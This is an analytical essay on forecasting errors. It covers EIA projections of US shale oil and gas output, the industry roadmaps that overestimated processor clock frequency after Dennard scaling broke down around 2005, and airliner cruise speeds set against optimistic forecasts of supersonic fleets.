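In 2010 the EIA projected that the United States would produce 6.1 million barrels of crude oil a day (b/d) in 2019, but the country produced 12.2 million. The EIA's projections for shale were too low for about a decade, much as the IEA's were for solar power. The price of oil complicates this case, because producers drill more when oil is expensive, and the price more than halved in the middle of the boom.

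### How shale became a source of supply

Geologists had long known that shale and similar "tight" rocks held oil and gas, but for decades producers got little out of them because the pores connect too poorly for much to flow into an ordinary vertical well. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing changed this. In horizontal drilling, the driller turns the well sideways when it reaches the right layer and continues along it. In hydraulic fracturing, a crew pumps water and sand into the well at high pressure, so that the water cracks the rock and the sand holds the cracks open. According to *Oil and Natural Gas Resources and Technology*, an EIA analysis (Van Wagener, 2018), tight rock accounted for 17% of US crude oil in 2008 and 54% in 2017. The shares for gas were almost the same.

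Whether a site is worth drilling depends on what the well costs and how much it yields over its life. For example, an $8 million well that yields 100,000 barrels costs $80 per barrel before running expenses, so it loses money if oil sells for $60. If better fracturing doubles the yield, the cost per barrel falls to $40, and a lot of rock that wasn't worth drilling becomes profitable. In the Eagle Ford field in Texas, the expected lifetime yield of an average horizontal well rose from about 50,000 barrels in 2008 to more than 200,000 in 2014.

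Output from a shale well drops steeply at first, so producers have to keep drilling just to hold total output steady. In Van Wagener's account, a field's average yield per well rises quickly early on, as producers find the "sweet spots", where a well can yield ten times as much as in the poorer parts. The average falls later, as producers drill wells so close together that they interfere with one another, and move out to poorer rock. National output can still rise while old fields decline, as long as producers have new fields or new layers to drill.

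### Projections and output

The EIA publishes reviews that compare its old projections with what happened. The table uses figures for 2019, the last year before the pandemic, from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). The projections are from the central Reference case.

| Edition | Crude oil in 2019, million b/d | Error | Natural gas in 2019, trillion cubic feet | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
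| 2005 | 5.2 | −57% | 22.0 | −35% |
| 2008 | 6.3 | −49% | 19.4 | −42% |
| 2010 | 6.1 | −51% | 19.8 | −41% |
| 2012 | 6.6 | −46% | 24.8 | −26% |
| 2014 | 9.6 | −22% | 28.2 | −16% |
| 2016 | 9.2 | −25% | 29.6 | −12% |
| 2018 | 10.4 | −15% | 31.2 | −7% |
| *Actual* | *12.2* | | *33.7* | |

Part of the improvement in later editions comes from forecasting over a shorter period. Comparing each edition's projection for exactly five years ahead removes that effect. On this measure, the crude oil projection was 19% too low in the 2008 edition, 39% in the 2010 edition, 31% in the 2012 edition and 22% in the 2014 edition. The EIA improved its projections, but only after several years of large errors.

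The EIA's February 2026 review found that gas production in some years exceeded even the agency's High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes more recoverable oil and gas and faster technical progress than its Reference case. Crude oil output mostly stayed between the low-supply and high-supply cases, though even the optimistic projections underestimated how fast it would grow.

These errors affected other parts of the *Annual Energy Outlook*. Every edition from 1998 to 2018 showed the United States as a net importer of petroleum through 2020, but it became a net exporter in late 2019. Cheap shale gas also displaced coal in power stations, so underestimating shale gas led the EIA to overestimate coal. Nearly 98% of its projections of coal-fired electricity since the 2007 edition were too high.

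### The record before shale

Before the boom, the EIA's crude oil projections had been too high 51% of the time, with an average error of about 5%, according to the 2006 edition of its *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*. The share that were too high fell to 39% in the 2018 edition and 32% in the 2022 edition, while the average error rose to 19% by the 2022 edition. The later percentages understate the change because they still include the older projections.

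An even split between high and low projections can hide long runs of error in one direction. The mid-1990s editions were too low on crude oil for about ten years, while most later editions were too high. Fourteen of the 16 projections for 2008 were too high, but every projection for 2012 was too low, including those from the 1990s.

The past errors for gas were even more misleading. EIA's *Natural Gas Production, Projected vs. Actual* shows that all 13 editions with a figure for 2005 overestimated production that year, by an average of 13%. A forecaster who corrected for this in 2006 would have lowered the next projection just before output rose sharply. The 2006 edition's figure for 2013 was already 19% too low, and the correction would have made it 29% too low. Correcting solar forecasts for their past errors failed in 2026 for the same reason, although that correction raised the forecast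 instead of lowering it.

### Why the projections were too low

The EIA attributes its forecast errors mainly to technology. From about 2008, longer horizontal wells, better fracturing and higher recovery rates cut costs by more than its model allowed. In 2018, after a decade of these errors, the agency still assumed that the yield of a new tight-rock well would rise by only 1% a year in areas that producers were already developing, 3% elsewhere, and 6% while drilling in a new area was getting under way. At 6% a year, yield would rise by 42% in six years. The yield of the average Eagle Ford well quadrupled in six years, a rise of about 26% a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of that increase came from finding the best counties, which producers can do only once in each field.

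The EIA also had little information about rock that nobody had drilled. It estimates future yields from producing wells, so its estimates for a field improve only as producers drill there. Its projection of crude output in 2019 rose by 45% between the 2012 and 2014 editions. Policy matters much less here than it did for solar power. Congress lifted restrictions on crude oil exports in late 2015, which helped producers sell abroad, but by then the projections had been far too low for several years.

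Oil prices explain part of the error in the older editions. The EIA feeds an assumed path of oil prices into its model, and in 2005 it assumed that imported oil would cost $31 a barrel in 2012. The actual price was $101, which made far more drilling worthwhile. In the 2010 edition, the EIA assumed too high a price, $116 a barrel for 2019, and the United States produced twice the projected amount of oil at half that price. For gas, it assumed that power stations would pay $7.53 per million British thermal units in 2019. They paid $2.88, and producers still supplied 70% more gas than projected. Shale helped to push gas prices down, so the errors in projected gas output and prices came partly from the same mistake about technology.

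#### The price fall of 2014 to 2016

The average cost of imported crude fell from $98 a barrel in 2013 to $39 in 2016. Shale drilling slowed, but US oil output fell by only 6% between 2015 and 2016, and by 2018 it was well above its old peak.

| Year | Price of imported crude | US crude output, million b/d |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $90 | 8.7 |
| 2015 | $46 | 9.4 |
| 2016 | $39 | 8.9 |
| 2017 | $49 | 9.4 |
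| 2018 | $61 | 11.0 |

In the Eagle Ford, producers responded by leaving the poorer areas and improving their operations. The average yield per well fell slightly because they were packing more wells into the most productive areas.

The price fall briefly reversed the EIA's error, and its 2014 and 2015 editions overestimated 2016 output by 7% to 8%. The 2014 edition had assumed a 2016 price of $91, more than double the actual price, but this led to only a modest error in output.

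The 2016 edition is a better test because its price assumptions for 2016, 2017 and 2018 were all within 3% of the actual prices. Its projection of crude output for 2018 was still 18% too low, so the most likely explanation is that the EIA again underestimated how much oil each dollar of spending would produce.

The EIA's next error was an overprediction. Its 2020 edition projected 13.7 million b/d for 2021, but then the pandemic cut demand and output fell, leaving the projection 22% too high. US output did not reach the projected level until 2025.

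### Would extrapolation have done better?

US crude output grew by 8.5% a year between 2008 and 2019. The next table compares the Reference case with what a forecaster would have predicted at about the same time by extending the average growth rate since 2008.

| Data up to | Year forecast | Extrapolation, million b/d | EIA, million b/d | Actual, million b/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2019 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
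| 2014 | 2019 | 13.8 | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| 2017 | 2025 | 16.3 | 11–12 | 13.7 |

Extrapolation was clearly better in 2012. In both 2014 and 2017, the two methods missed by about the same amount in opposite directions. Extrapolating from 2019 would have given 19.9 million b/d for 2025, which is 46% too high. Growth had slowed to about 2% a year by then. Starting the trend in 2008 also favours extrapolation in the early rows, because that year was the low point of US output and nobody knew at the time that a new trend had begun.

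### David Hughes's criticism

While the EIA was underpredicting shale output, its best-known critic accused it of overpredicting. David Hughes, a geoscientist who spent 32 years at the Geological Survey of Canada, wrote a series of reports for the Post Carbon Institute, a California group that campaigns for a more sustainable economy. He argued that wells decline quickly, that each field has a limited number of good drilling sites, and that the EIA was forecasting decades of output that the fields could not produce.

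Hughes had his clearest success with California's Monterey Formation. The EIA had estimated that the formation held nearly two thirds of the recoverable tight oil in the 48 contiguous states. In 2013 Hughes used well data to show that this estimate was far too high, and a few months later the EIA cut it by 96%, according to a 2018 Common Dreams article by his publisher.

Yet US oil output rose by 64% between 2013 and 2019. The Monterey was expected to supply oil in the future but had contributed almost nothing so far, so removing it from the estimates did not slow growth in other fields.

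His broader criticism held up less well. For a 2014 report, Hughes analysed more than 80,000 wells in twelve fields that supplied nearly nine tenths of US shale oil and gas, and concluded that the EIA's forecasts were "overly optimistic" (*The Revolution That Wasn't*, Common Dreams, 2014). *2016 Tight Oil Reality Check* (Hughes, 2016) revisited the subject, and in 2018 he called the 2017 edition of the forecasts "extremely optimistic". In 2021 he examined 13 fields and rated the EIA's forecast "moderately optimistic" for five, "highly optimistic" for five and "extremely optimistic" for three (Resource Insights, 2021). The table compares the editions he examined with national output in 2021, a year that favours him because the pandemic had reduced production.

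| Hughes's report | EIA edition he examined | Crude oil projection for 2021 | Gas projection for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 16% too low | 13% too low |
| 2016 | 2016 | 16% too low | 9% too low |
| 2018 | 2017 | 10% too low | 9% too low |
| 2021 | 2021 | Almost exact | 5% too low |

Someone who relied on Hughes's reports would have expected the EIA's projections to prove too high within a few years, but they were too low. He treated what known fields could produce, at roughly their current productivity, as the limit for the whole country. Producers got more from each well and moved their drilling, above all to the Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, which now supplies nearly half of US crude. The argument isn't settled, because Hughes was mostly concerned with output up to 2040 or 2050, and the EIA's own account of how fields age supports much of his reasoning.

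### Has output peaked?

In the spring of 2025, the boom looked as though it might be over. The head of Diamondback Energy, a large Permian producer, told shareholders that onshore output had probably peaked, and the analyst Rory Johnston called it "peak shale at this price". Axios' *Projected crude-oil dip undercuts "drill baby drill" symbolism* (2025) reports that the EIA expected output to fall in 2026, citing a steeper drop in active rigs than it had foreseen. S&P Global expected output to average just under 13 million b/d that year.

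Instead, output reached 14.03 million b/d in the week to 13 November 2026, a record, according to EIA data in Charter'97's *The U.S. Set A New Record For Daily Oil Production* (2026). The EIA had raised its forecast for 2026 step by step:

| Date of forecast | US crude output in 2026, million b/d |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | 13.3 |
| December 2025 | 13.5 |
| February 2026 | 13.6 |
| September 2026 | 13.8 |
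| October 2026 | 13.9 |

Much of the later increases resulted from fighting in the Middle East, which disrupted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz from March 2026 and sent prices soaring. In February, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that in 2027 Brent crude, the international benchmark, would cost $53 a barrel and the US would produce 13.3 million b/d. By October the EIA expected $84 and 14.3 million b/d. But about half of the increase in the 2026 forecast came before the war, when the EIA still expected prices to fall. The agency had again slightly underestimated output, for reasons other than price.

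Shale also accounts for only part of the recent growth in US crude output. Output in the first half of 2026 was 0.3 million b/d higher than a year earlier, and EIA's *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) attributes 0.2 million b/d of that increase to offshore fields in the Gulf. The EIA expects Permian output to grow by only 3% in 2026, despite high prices.

The EIA's long-range projections in the 2026 *Annual Energy Outlook*, published in April, still show crude output peaking at 13.62 million b/d in 2027 and then declining into the mid-2030s (Reuters, *US crude output to fall next decade on sub-$70 Brent price forecast*, 2026). Output has already exceeded that level, although the EIA had assumed Brent would stay below $70 until 2030. In most cases, projected output in 2050 is between 12.4 and 12.7 million b/d, more than the 11 to 12 million the EIA projected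 in 2018. The EIA has also renamed its Reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline" (*AEO2026 Release Presentation*, 2026).

The EIA expects gas production to keep growing from its record of 107.7 billion cubic feet a day in 2025. In most of its scenarios, production is 20–40% higher in 2050, and exports of liquefied gas account for most of the increase (EIA, 2026). Production would grow about 1% a year, compared with nearly 5% between 2008 and 2019.

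The rig count has recently been the least reliable of the signs that people cite for a coming peak in oil production. The number of rigs fell in 2025, but output rose by 0.4 million b/d, mostly in the Permian. The supply of good drilling sites is more worrying, and the EIA itself now refers to "dwindling prime drilling acreage".

If producers are running out of good sites, the price they need to break even should rise. In a survey the EIA cited in January 2026, oil executives put that price at $61 a barrel in the Midland Basin and $62 in the Delaware Basin, the two main parts of the Permian. In the March 2026 survey it was $69 in the Midland but only $63 in the Delaware. Poorer sites could explain the increase in the Midland, but so could more expensive equipment and labour. US crude averaged $84 through August, well above these break-even prices, so the records set in 2026 are weak evidence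 of whether shale output could keep growing at the $65 that producers received in 2025.

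## Processor clock frequency and its halt around 2005

The chip industry eventually overestimated growth in processor clock frequency greatly, whereas forecasters repeatedly underestimated growth in solar power and shale. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005), part of the industry's official roadmap, projected that processors would run at 15.1 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) in 2010 and 73.1 GHz in 2020. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 GHz in 2005 and only about 5 GHz in 2020.

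A processor works in steps, and each tick of its clock starts a new one. Between two ticks, a signal has to pass through a chain of gates, small groups of transistors that carry out basic logical operations. If the slowest chain takes one nanosecond, the clock can tick a billion times a second, or 1 GHz. In the 1990s, engineers raised the frequency both by making each gate faster and by putting fewer gates in each chain.

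### Dennard scaling

Packing more transistors onto a chip and switching them more often ought to produce more heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed how to avoid this. Engineers should shrink every dimension of the transistor by a factor κ, and lower the voltage by the same factor. As the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) explains, κ was typically 1.4 for each new generation of manufacturing technology. Shrinking by κ has three effects:

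- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its former area, so κ² times as many fit in the same space.
- Each gate switches in 1/κ of the time, so the clock can run κ times as fast.
- The capacitance of each gate (the charge it stores per volt) falls to 1/κ, because the wires are shorter.

The power that a chip uses per unit of area is

P = N × C × f × V²,

where N is the number of gates in that area, C is the capacitance of each gate, f is the clock frequency and V is the supply voltage. Multiplying the four changes together gives

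κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)² = 1.

The table shows one generation for an imaginary chip, assuming the same share of its gates switches in each cycle. The new chip has twice as many transistors and runs 40% faster, but gives off no more heat.

| | Old chip | Dennard scaling | Same voltage as before | Typical practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 10 million | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
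| Voltage | 2.0 V | 1.4 V | 2.0 V | 1.7 V |
| Frequency | 500 MHz | 700 MHz | 700 MHz | 1,000 MHz |
| Power | 20 W | 20 W | 39 W | 40 W |

The last column uses rates from ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005). Voltage historically fell by only about 15% per generation, instead of the 30% the theory required, while frequency doubled. At those rates, power doubles every generation.

### How frequency outran the theory

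In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (1999), Shekhar Borkar, who ran circuit research at Intel, compared Dennard scaling with the record of the company's processors. Under Dennard scaling, each generation shortens a gate's delay by 30%, which should raise frequency by 43%, but Borkar found that frequency had doubled with each generation. He credited better circuits and shorter chains of gates, after checking that designers hadn't achieved the doubling by using oversized transistors.

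Designers shortened the chains by pipelining, which divides the work on each instruction into more stages, as on an assembly line. Each stage does less, so the clock can tick faster. But every stage needs a latch to hold its result until the next tick, which adds some delay.

Engineers measure the time a pipeline stage takes in units of one standard gate delay. Suppose a stage has 24 units of logic and a latch that takes 3, for a total of 27. Halving the logic cuts the total to 15 and raises the frequency by 80%. Halving it again cuts the total to 9 but raises the frequency by only another 67%. A longer pipeline also wastes more work whenever the processor predicts the wrong next instruction.

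Designers were running out of room to raise frequency by fitting fewer gate delays into each clock cycle. According to ITRS, the cycle had shrunk from 32 gate delays to about 25 in a single generation, and the practical minimum was 10 to 12, so designers could halve the number about once more. After that, frequency could rise only as fast as transistor switching speed.

### Leakage and heat

Power set a tighter limit. A transistor turns on when the voltage applied to it passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they must lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But some current leaks through even when the transistor is off, and it depends on the threshold voltage V_t roughly as

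leakage current ∝ 10^(−V_t/S).

Borkar put S at about 100 millivolts for a chip at 100°C, so lowering the threshold by that much multiplies the leakage by ten. S depends on temperature and hardly at all on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't lower it.

He estimated that leakage power would grow about fivefold per generation. At that rate, a negligible 0.1 W of leakage in a chip that uses 80 W for switching would grow to 62.5 W four generations later. Leakage also increases as the chip gets hotter, which heats the chip further.

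Manufacturers therefore stopped lowering the voltage much once it reached about 1 volt. Each generation still doubled N and reduced C by 30%, so with V fixed, the clock would have had to run about 30% slower each time to keep the power per unit area constant. Designers held the frequency steady by using many of the new transistors for memory, where few switch in any one cycle, and by turning off idle parts of the chip, but they could no longer double the frequency.

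Intel reached this limit in 2004, when its fastest Pentium 4 desktop processors were using more than 100 W. In May it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a related design for servers. In October it dropped plans for a 4 GHz Pentium 4. The fastest Pentium 4, released that November, ran at 3.8 GHz.

#### The turn to several cores

In 2005 Intel began selling desktop chips with two cores, each a complete processor, running at up to 3.2 GHz. Because power is proportional to frequency times voltage squared, reducing both frequency and voltage by 20% cuts a core's power to 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work, which made the design attractive.

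The alternative was to build a larger, more complicated single core. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, cites an observation by his Intel colleague Fred Pollack that a core with twice the area is only about 1.4 times as fast. A second core, however, helps only if programmers can divide the work between the two, whereas a faster clock speeds up almost any program without changes.

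### The warnings

Engineers had written about the problem long before 2004. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not improve as transistors shrank. In 1995 Dennard, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for transistors up to 2004 and judged that leakage would remain manageable until about then.

Borkar's 1999 paper quantified the warning. If existing trends continued, the successor to a 100 W processor of 1999 would use about 2,000 W in 2010, even if voltages kept falling as Dennard scaling required. He also noted that chips already produced more heat per square centimetre than a kitchen hot plate.

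A reader could have used these figures to estimate roughly when clock frequency would stop rising. Growth from 100 to 2,000 W in eleven years means power doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, power would have reached 200 W in about 2001, and Borkar considered 200 W a practical target for a large chip. If the true limit was 400 W, power would have reached it in 2004. Both dates are close to the actual halt around 2005.

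Borkar had shown that the old trends in frequency, voltage and chip size couldn't all continue, but he left open which would end and did not forecast that it would be frequency. He recommended limiting chip size and continuing to lower the voltage, and asked whether designers should aim for a balance of speed and energy instead of speed alone.

In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, showed a chip conference what the trends implied for power consumption through 2008. He called the results "prohibitively large for any practical application", said that business as usual would not work, and proposed putting several processors on one chip. Yet he also predicted that the microprocessor of 2010 would run at 20 to 30 GHz, at least five times the speed that desktop chips actually reached.

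Gelsinger had reason to distrust cautious forecasts. In 1989, he and his colleagues predicted that the microprocessor of 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz, which seemed bold at the time. The Pentium 4, released in late 2000, ran at 1.5 GHz, six times that speed. He told the conference that Intel had clearly underestimated what was possible and presented his new forecast as a successor to the old one.

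It was also reasonable to expect a new technology to revive the trend, because one had done so before. Gelsinger noted that processor frequency had levelled off in the mid-1980s and picked up again after manufacturers switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses less power. But Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* had pointed out in 1995 that power was becoming a problem for CMOS too, and that this time no replacement was in sight.

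### The industry roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint project of chip-industry associations in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan. It was meant to tell suppliers of equipment and materials what chipmakers would need over the next fifteen years. More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 edition.

Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, gives that edition's frequency figures. Here they are beside the fastest Pentium 4 on sale by the end of each year:

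| Year | 2001 edition | Fastest Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 GHz | 2.0 GHz |
| 2002 | 2.3 GHz | 3.1 GHz |
| 2003 | 3.1 GHz | 3.2 GHz |
| 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 3.8 GHz |

The same projections were too low for two years, about right for the next two, and then 36% too high. A forecaster who checked them at the end of 2002 would have found them about a quarter too low and might well have raised the later figures.

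The editions before and after it were similar. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) is the American forerunner of the ITRS, and an update from ITRS (2000) lists the figures from the 1999 edition. The next table compares their projections, in GHz, with typical top speeds of desktop processors. Figures marked "about" in the first three rows are interpolated between years listed in the editions.

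| Edition | 2005 | 2007 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 3.0 | about 4.2 | about 7.1 | – | – |
| 1999 | 3.5 | about 5.0 | about 8.4 | – | – |
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 11.5 | about 25 | – |
| 2005 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 33.4 | 73.1 |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| *Actual* | *3.8* | *3–4* | *3–4* | *4–5* | *about 5* |

The projected clock frequency for 2010 rose with every edition up to 2005, more than doubling overall. The 2005 edition was the least accurate, even though Intel had cancelled its fastest designs in 2004. That edition's figure for 2005 was already 37% too high.

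The projections were too high for other kinds of computers as well. IBM's mainframe processors, which were among the fastest on the market, ran at 5.2 GHz in 2010, about a third of what the 2005 edition projected.

The 1997 and 1999 editions also forecast a second, slower frequency for signals that cross the whole chip. The 1999 edition put this at 2.0 GHz in 2005 and 3.0 GHz in 2011, which looks better in hindsight than the faster forecast. But the 2005 figure was too low, and the 2011 figure was close largely by accident, because the forecast assumed that long wires would limit the clock. Designers avoided that limit by letting signals take several cycles to cross the chip.

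#### Why the projections stayed high

Andrew Kahng, who chaired the design group for the roadmap's 2001 edition, told a summer school in June 2002 that frequency could not keep doubling with each generation. He cited the shrinking scope for pipelining and the slow fall in voltage as limits, and said that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. His group had partly allowed for these limits by projecting that frequency would double about every three years up to 2010 instead of every two, but even that was much too fast.

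*Chip Industry Entering New Era* (July 2005) quoted Bob Doering, a Texas Instruments executive on the roadmap committee, as calling the proposed 2005 edition "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures. The main change for frequency was the assumption that designers could shorten the clock cycle to 12 gate delays, compared with a minimum of 16 in the 2001 edition. That change alone makes the clock a third faster and accounts for nearly all of the increase in the projection for 2010.

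From 2007 onwards, the projected frequency followed the switching speed of a single transistor, which was expected to rise by about 17% a year. Single transistors did keep getting faster, but the projection was wrong because a chip with billions of them could not run at the speed they allowed.

Other figures in the same edition were evidence against its frequency forecast. ITRS capped the power of a high-performance chip at 198 W from 2008 to 2020, while forecasting that frequency would rise 14-fold between 2005 and 2020 and voltage would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 V. According to the power formula, the total capacitance switched in each cycle would have to fall by about 80% to stay under the cap, even though the chip was to have 32 times as many transistors. ITRS acknowledged in *System Drivers* that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limit nearly fourfold by 2020,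 but it did not reduce the frequency figures to fit.

One defence is that these figures were targets. The Semiconductor Industry Association described its 1997 figures as targets that leading companies needed to beat, and expected many to be obsolete within two or three years. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the project's tensions. The roadmap also marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet, which engineers called "red bricks". An ambitious target can be useful even if the industry misses it, because suppliers can use it to decide where to direct their research.

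This defence has the same weakness as the IEA's defence of its solar scenarios. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) says it "predicts the main trends" over fifteen years, and the 2005 edition calls its frequency figures a forecast. A software company that expected single processors to become ten times faster would have planned wrongly, whatever the roadmap was intended to do.

#### The revision of 2007

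ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) finally linked frequency to power. The design group cut expected growth from 17% to about 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip within 200 W. This lowered the projection for 2020 from 73.1 to 12.4 GHz, which was still more than twice the actual frequency because growth was only about 2% a year between 2005 and 2020.

Engineers had identified the limit years in advance, but the official projections did not properly reflect it until about three years after the trend stopped. This supports the view that people who understand what drives a trend can see its end coming, but it also shows how hard it is to act on such a warning. Borkar and Gelsinger understood the power problem as well as anyone, yet neither forecast a halt at 4 GHz. Frequency had beaten Intel's forecast for years, and the industry gave that record more weight than a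 calculation it had already published.

### Transistor counts kept rising

The transistor count, which Moore's law describes, kept growing after 2005, but clock frequency stopped rising once voltages stopped falling. The count depends mainly on how small manufacturers can make a transistor, while frequency also depends on how much heat the chip can get rid of. Many people had treated the two as one trend because Dennard scaling had improved both at once.

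Both the 2005 and 2007 editions of the roadmap projected that a high-performance processor would have 2.2 billion transistors in 2010, and Intel's largest server processor that year had 2.3 billion. But the 2005 edition's frequency projection for 2010 was about four times too high. Gelsinger's 2001 forecast was also too high on frequency but close on transistors. He predicted a billion transistors for 2010, and Intel's best desktop chip had just under 1.2 billion.

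Transistor counts have since grown far more than clock frequencies. The Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors and ran at up to 3.8 GHz. Apple's M4, a 2024 chip for tablets and laptops, has 28 billion transistors and runs at about 4.4 GHz, so it has 224 times as many transistors but a clock only 16% faster. Whether Moore's law "ended" around 2005 therefore depends on whether it is measured by transistor count or clock frequency. People had also often predicted that transistors would stop shrinking, and those predictions failed.

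Processors have also become faster in ways that clock frequency doesn't measure. Designers used the extra transistors for more cores, larger memories and specialised circuits, and a modern core does more work per cycle than a Pentium 4 did.

Clock frequency has risen slowly since the mid-2000s. Fast desktop processors now reach between 5 and 6 GHz, usually in short bursts on one or two cores, and Intel's Core i9-14900KS reached 6.2 GHz in 2024. Server chips with more than a hundred cores generally run at 2 to 4 GHz. If frequency had kept doubling every two years after 2004, a processor in 2024 would have run at about 3,900 GHz.

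## Airliner cruise speed after the first jets

Processor clock speeds stalled because faster chips ran too hot. Airliner speeds also stalled, even though engineers built a faster plane, because hardly any airline wanted it.

The table gives cruise speeds in miles per hour (mph) from *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a 1980 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The last column is seats multiplied by speed, a rough measure of how much transport an aircraft supplies in an hour.

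| Aircraft | Introduced | Seats | Cruise speed, mph | Seat-miles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Tri-Motor | 1926 | 12 | 115 | 1,380 |
| Douglas DC-3 | 1936 | 21 | 180 | 3,780 |
| Douglas DC-6 | 1948 | 58 | 300 | 17,400 |
| Boeing 707 | 1958 | 122 | 525 | 64,050 |
| Douglas DC-8-61 | 1967 | 251 | 600 | 150,600 |
| Boeing 747 | 1970 | 405 | 575 | 232,875 |
| Concorde | 1976 | 90 | 1,300 | 117,000 |

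Between the Tri-Motor and the 707, cruise speed grew by 4.9% a year, doubling about every 15 years. Extending that growth from 1958 gives about 1,230 mph in 1976, when Concorde arrived almost exactly on trend. Other airliners fell far behind the trend and still fly at 550 to 600 mph, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's announcement *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026).

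The early rise was less smooth than it looks in the table. The Lockheed Orion of 1931 cruised at 224 mph, faster than the DC-3 five years later, but it had only six seats.

Astral Codex Ten uses the airspeed record as its example, and that record kept climbing for almost two decades after airliner cruise speed levelled off. A record aircraft has to fly fast only once, with a crew of one or two, and a government usually pays for it. In 1956 a British research jet set the record at 1,132 mph, when airliners like the DC-6 cruised at 300 mph. An American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 2,193 mph in 1976, and no jet has officially beaten that.

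The economist Saifedean Ammous points out that commercial flights now take longer than they once did. Flight International attributes the longer schedules to congestion and a shortage of infrastructure, so they are weak evidence about the aircraft themselves.

### Did speed ever beat its forecasts?

Nobody seems to have collected forecasts of airliner speed from the 1930s to the 1950s, as researchers have done with the IEA's solar projections, so the evidence is limited. Extrapolating the growth from 1926 to 1948 gives about 465 mph for 1958, 12% less than the 707 achieved. The jet engine accounts for this small underprediction.

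Some forecasts from the period were far too optimistic. In 1954 Peter Masefield, the head of British European Airways, expected 50-seat helicopters flying at about 160 mph to be in widespread use by 1964, and vertical-takeoff jets to make those helicopters obsolete by the end of the 1960s. Neither happened. But these forecasts were about new kinds of aircraft, so they don't show that people expected too much of ordinary airliners.

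### Forecasts of supersonic fleets

The forecasts of the 1960s are better documented but were much too high. FlightGlobal reports that forecasts presented at a 1967 International Air Transport Association technical conference put the market at 1,250 supersonic airliners between 1972 and 1978. British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250.

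Airlines received 14 Concordes, so the 1967 forecast was about 90 times too high, a larger error than the IEA's 39-fold underprediction of solar capacity in 2020. The Soviet Tu-144 hardly changes the comparison, because it carried passengers only briefly.

Later forecasts were also too high, including one in the National Research Council's *Aeronautical Technologies for the Twenty-First Century* (1992), which drew on a Boeing study for NASA.

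| Date | Forecast | Aircraft expected | Aircraft delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | All supersonic airliners, 1972–78 | 1,250 | 14 Concordes |
| 1967 | Concorde alone | At least 250 | 14 |
| 1980 | OTA, second-generation airliners, 1990–2010 | About 400 | 0 |
| 1989–92 | Boeing and the National Research Council, market by about 2015 | 600–1,500 | 0 |
| 2001 | Gulfstream, supersonic business jets | Up to 400 | 0 |

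For the later figures, OTA assumed that someone could develop a profitable and acceptably quiet aircraft, and the National Research Council called its own projections optimistic.

People acted on the 1967 figures. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, had trouble finding staff for the project. He recalled that many people at Boeing and the airlines expected supersonic aircraft to take all the business. Boeing therefore designed the 747 to work as a freighter, with the flight deck above the main deck so that crews could load cargo through the nose. By the late 1990s Boeing had built 1,200 of them, almost as many as the number of supersonic airliners forecast for 1978.

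### Why airliners stayed below the speed of sound

Air speeds up as it flows over a wing, so some of it reaches the speed of sound before the aircraft does. Shock waves then form and drag rises steeply, usually at about 80% to 85% of the speed of sound. Sound travels at about 660 mph at cruising altitude, and a typical airliner cruises just below the speed at which drag rises most steeply. Swept-back wings delay the rise but don't prevent it.

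The fuel an aircraft burns per mile is roughly proportional to

W / (η × L/D),

where W is its weight, η is the share of the fuel's energy that the engines turn into useful work, and L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. That ratio is about 17 for a 747 and about 7 for Concorde at cruise, so Concorde needed more than twice as much thrust for each tonne. Jet engines work more efficiently at high speed, but this recovers only part of the loss, so OTA still expected even an improved supersonic airliner to burn far more fuel per seat-mile.

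With these figures, supersonic flight was expensive but possible. Speed also saves money, because a faster aircraft can make more trips with the same crew. OTA estimated that flying at 2.0 to 2.4 times the speed of sound roughly doubles an aircraft's output once time on the ground is counted. By 1970, American supersonic designs would have cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as subsonic aircraft of the same size, and 1.35 to 1.45 times as much to operate per seat-mile.

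The cost gap between supersonic and subsonic airliners had been narrowing. OTA thought a supersonic airliner built in the early 1960s might have cost 5 to 10 times as much as the jets of the day, and industry officials expected the difference in operating costs to fall to 20–30% by about 1990. Forecasters who expected supersonic flight to become affordable were extending a real trend in cost.

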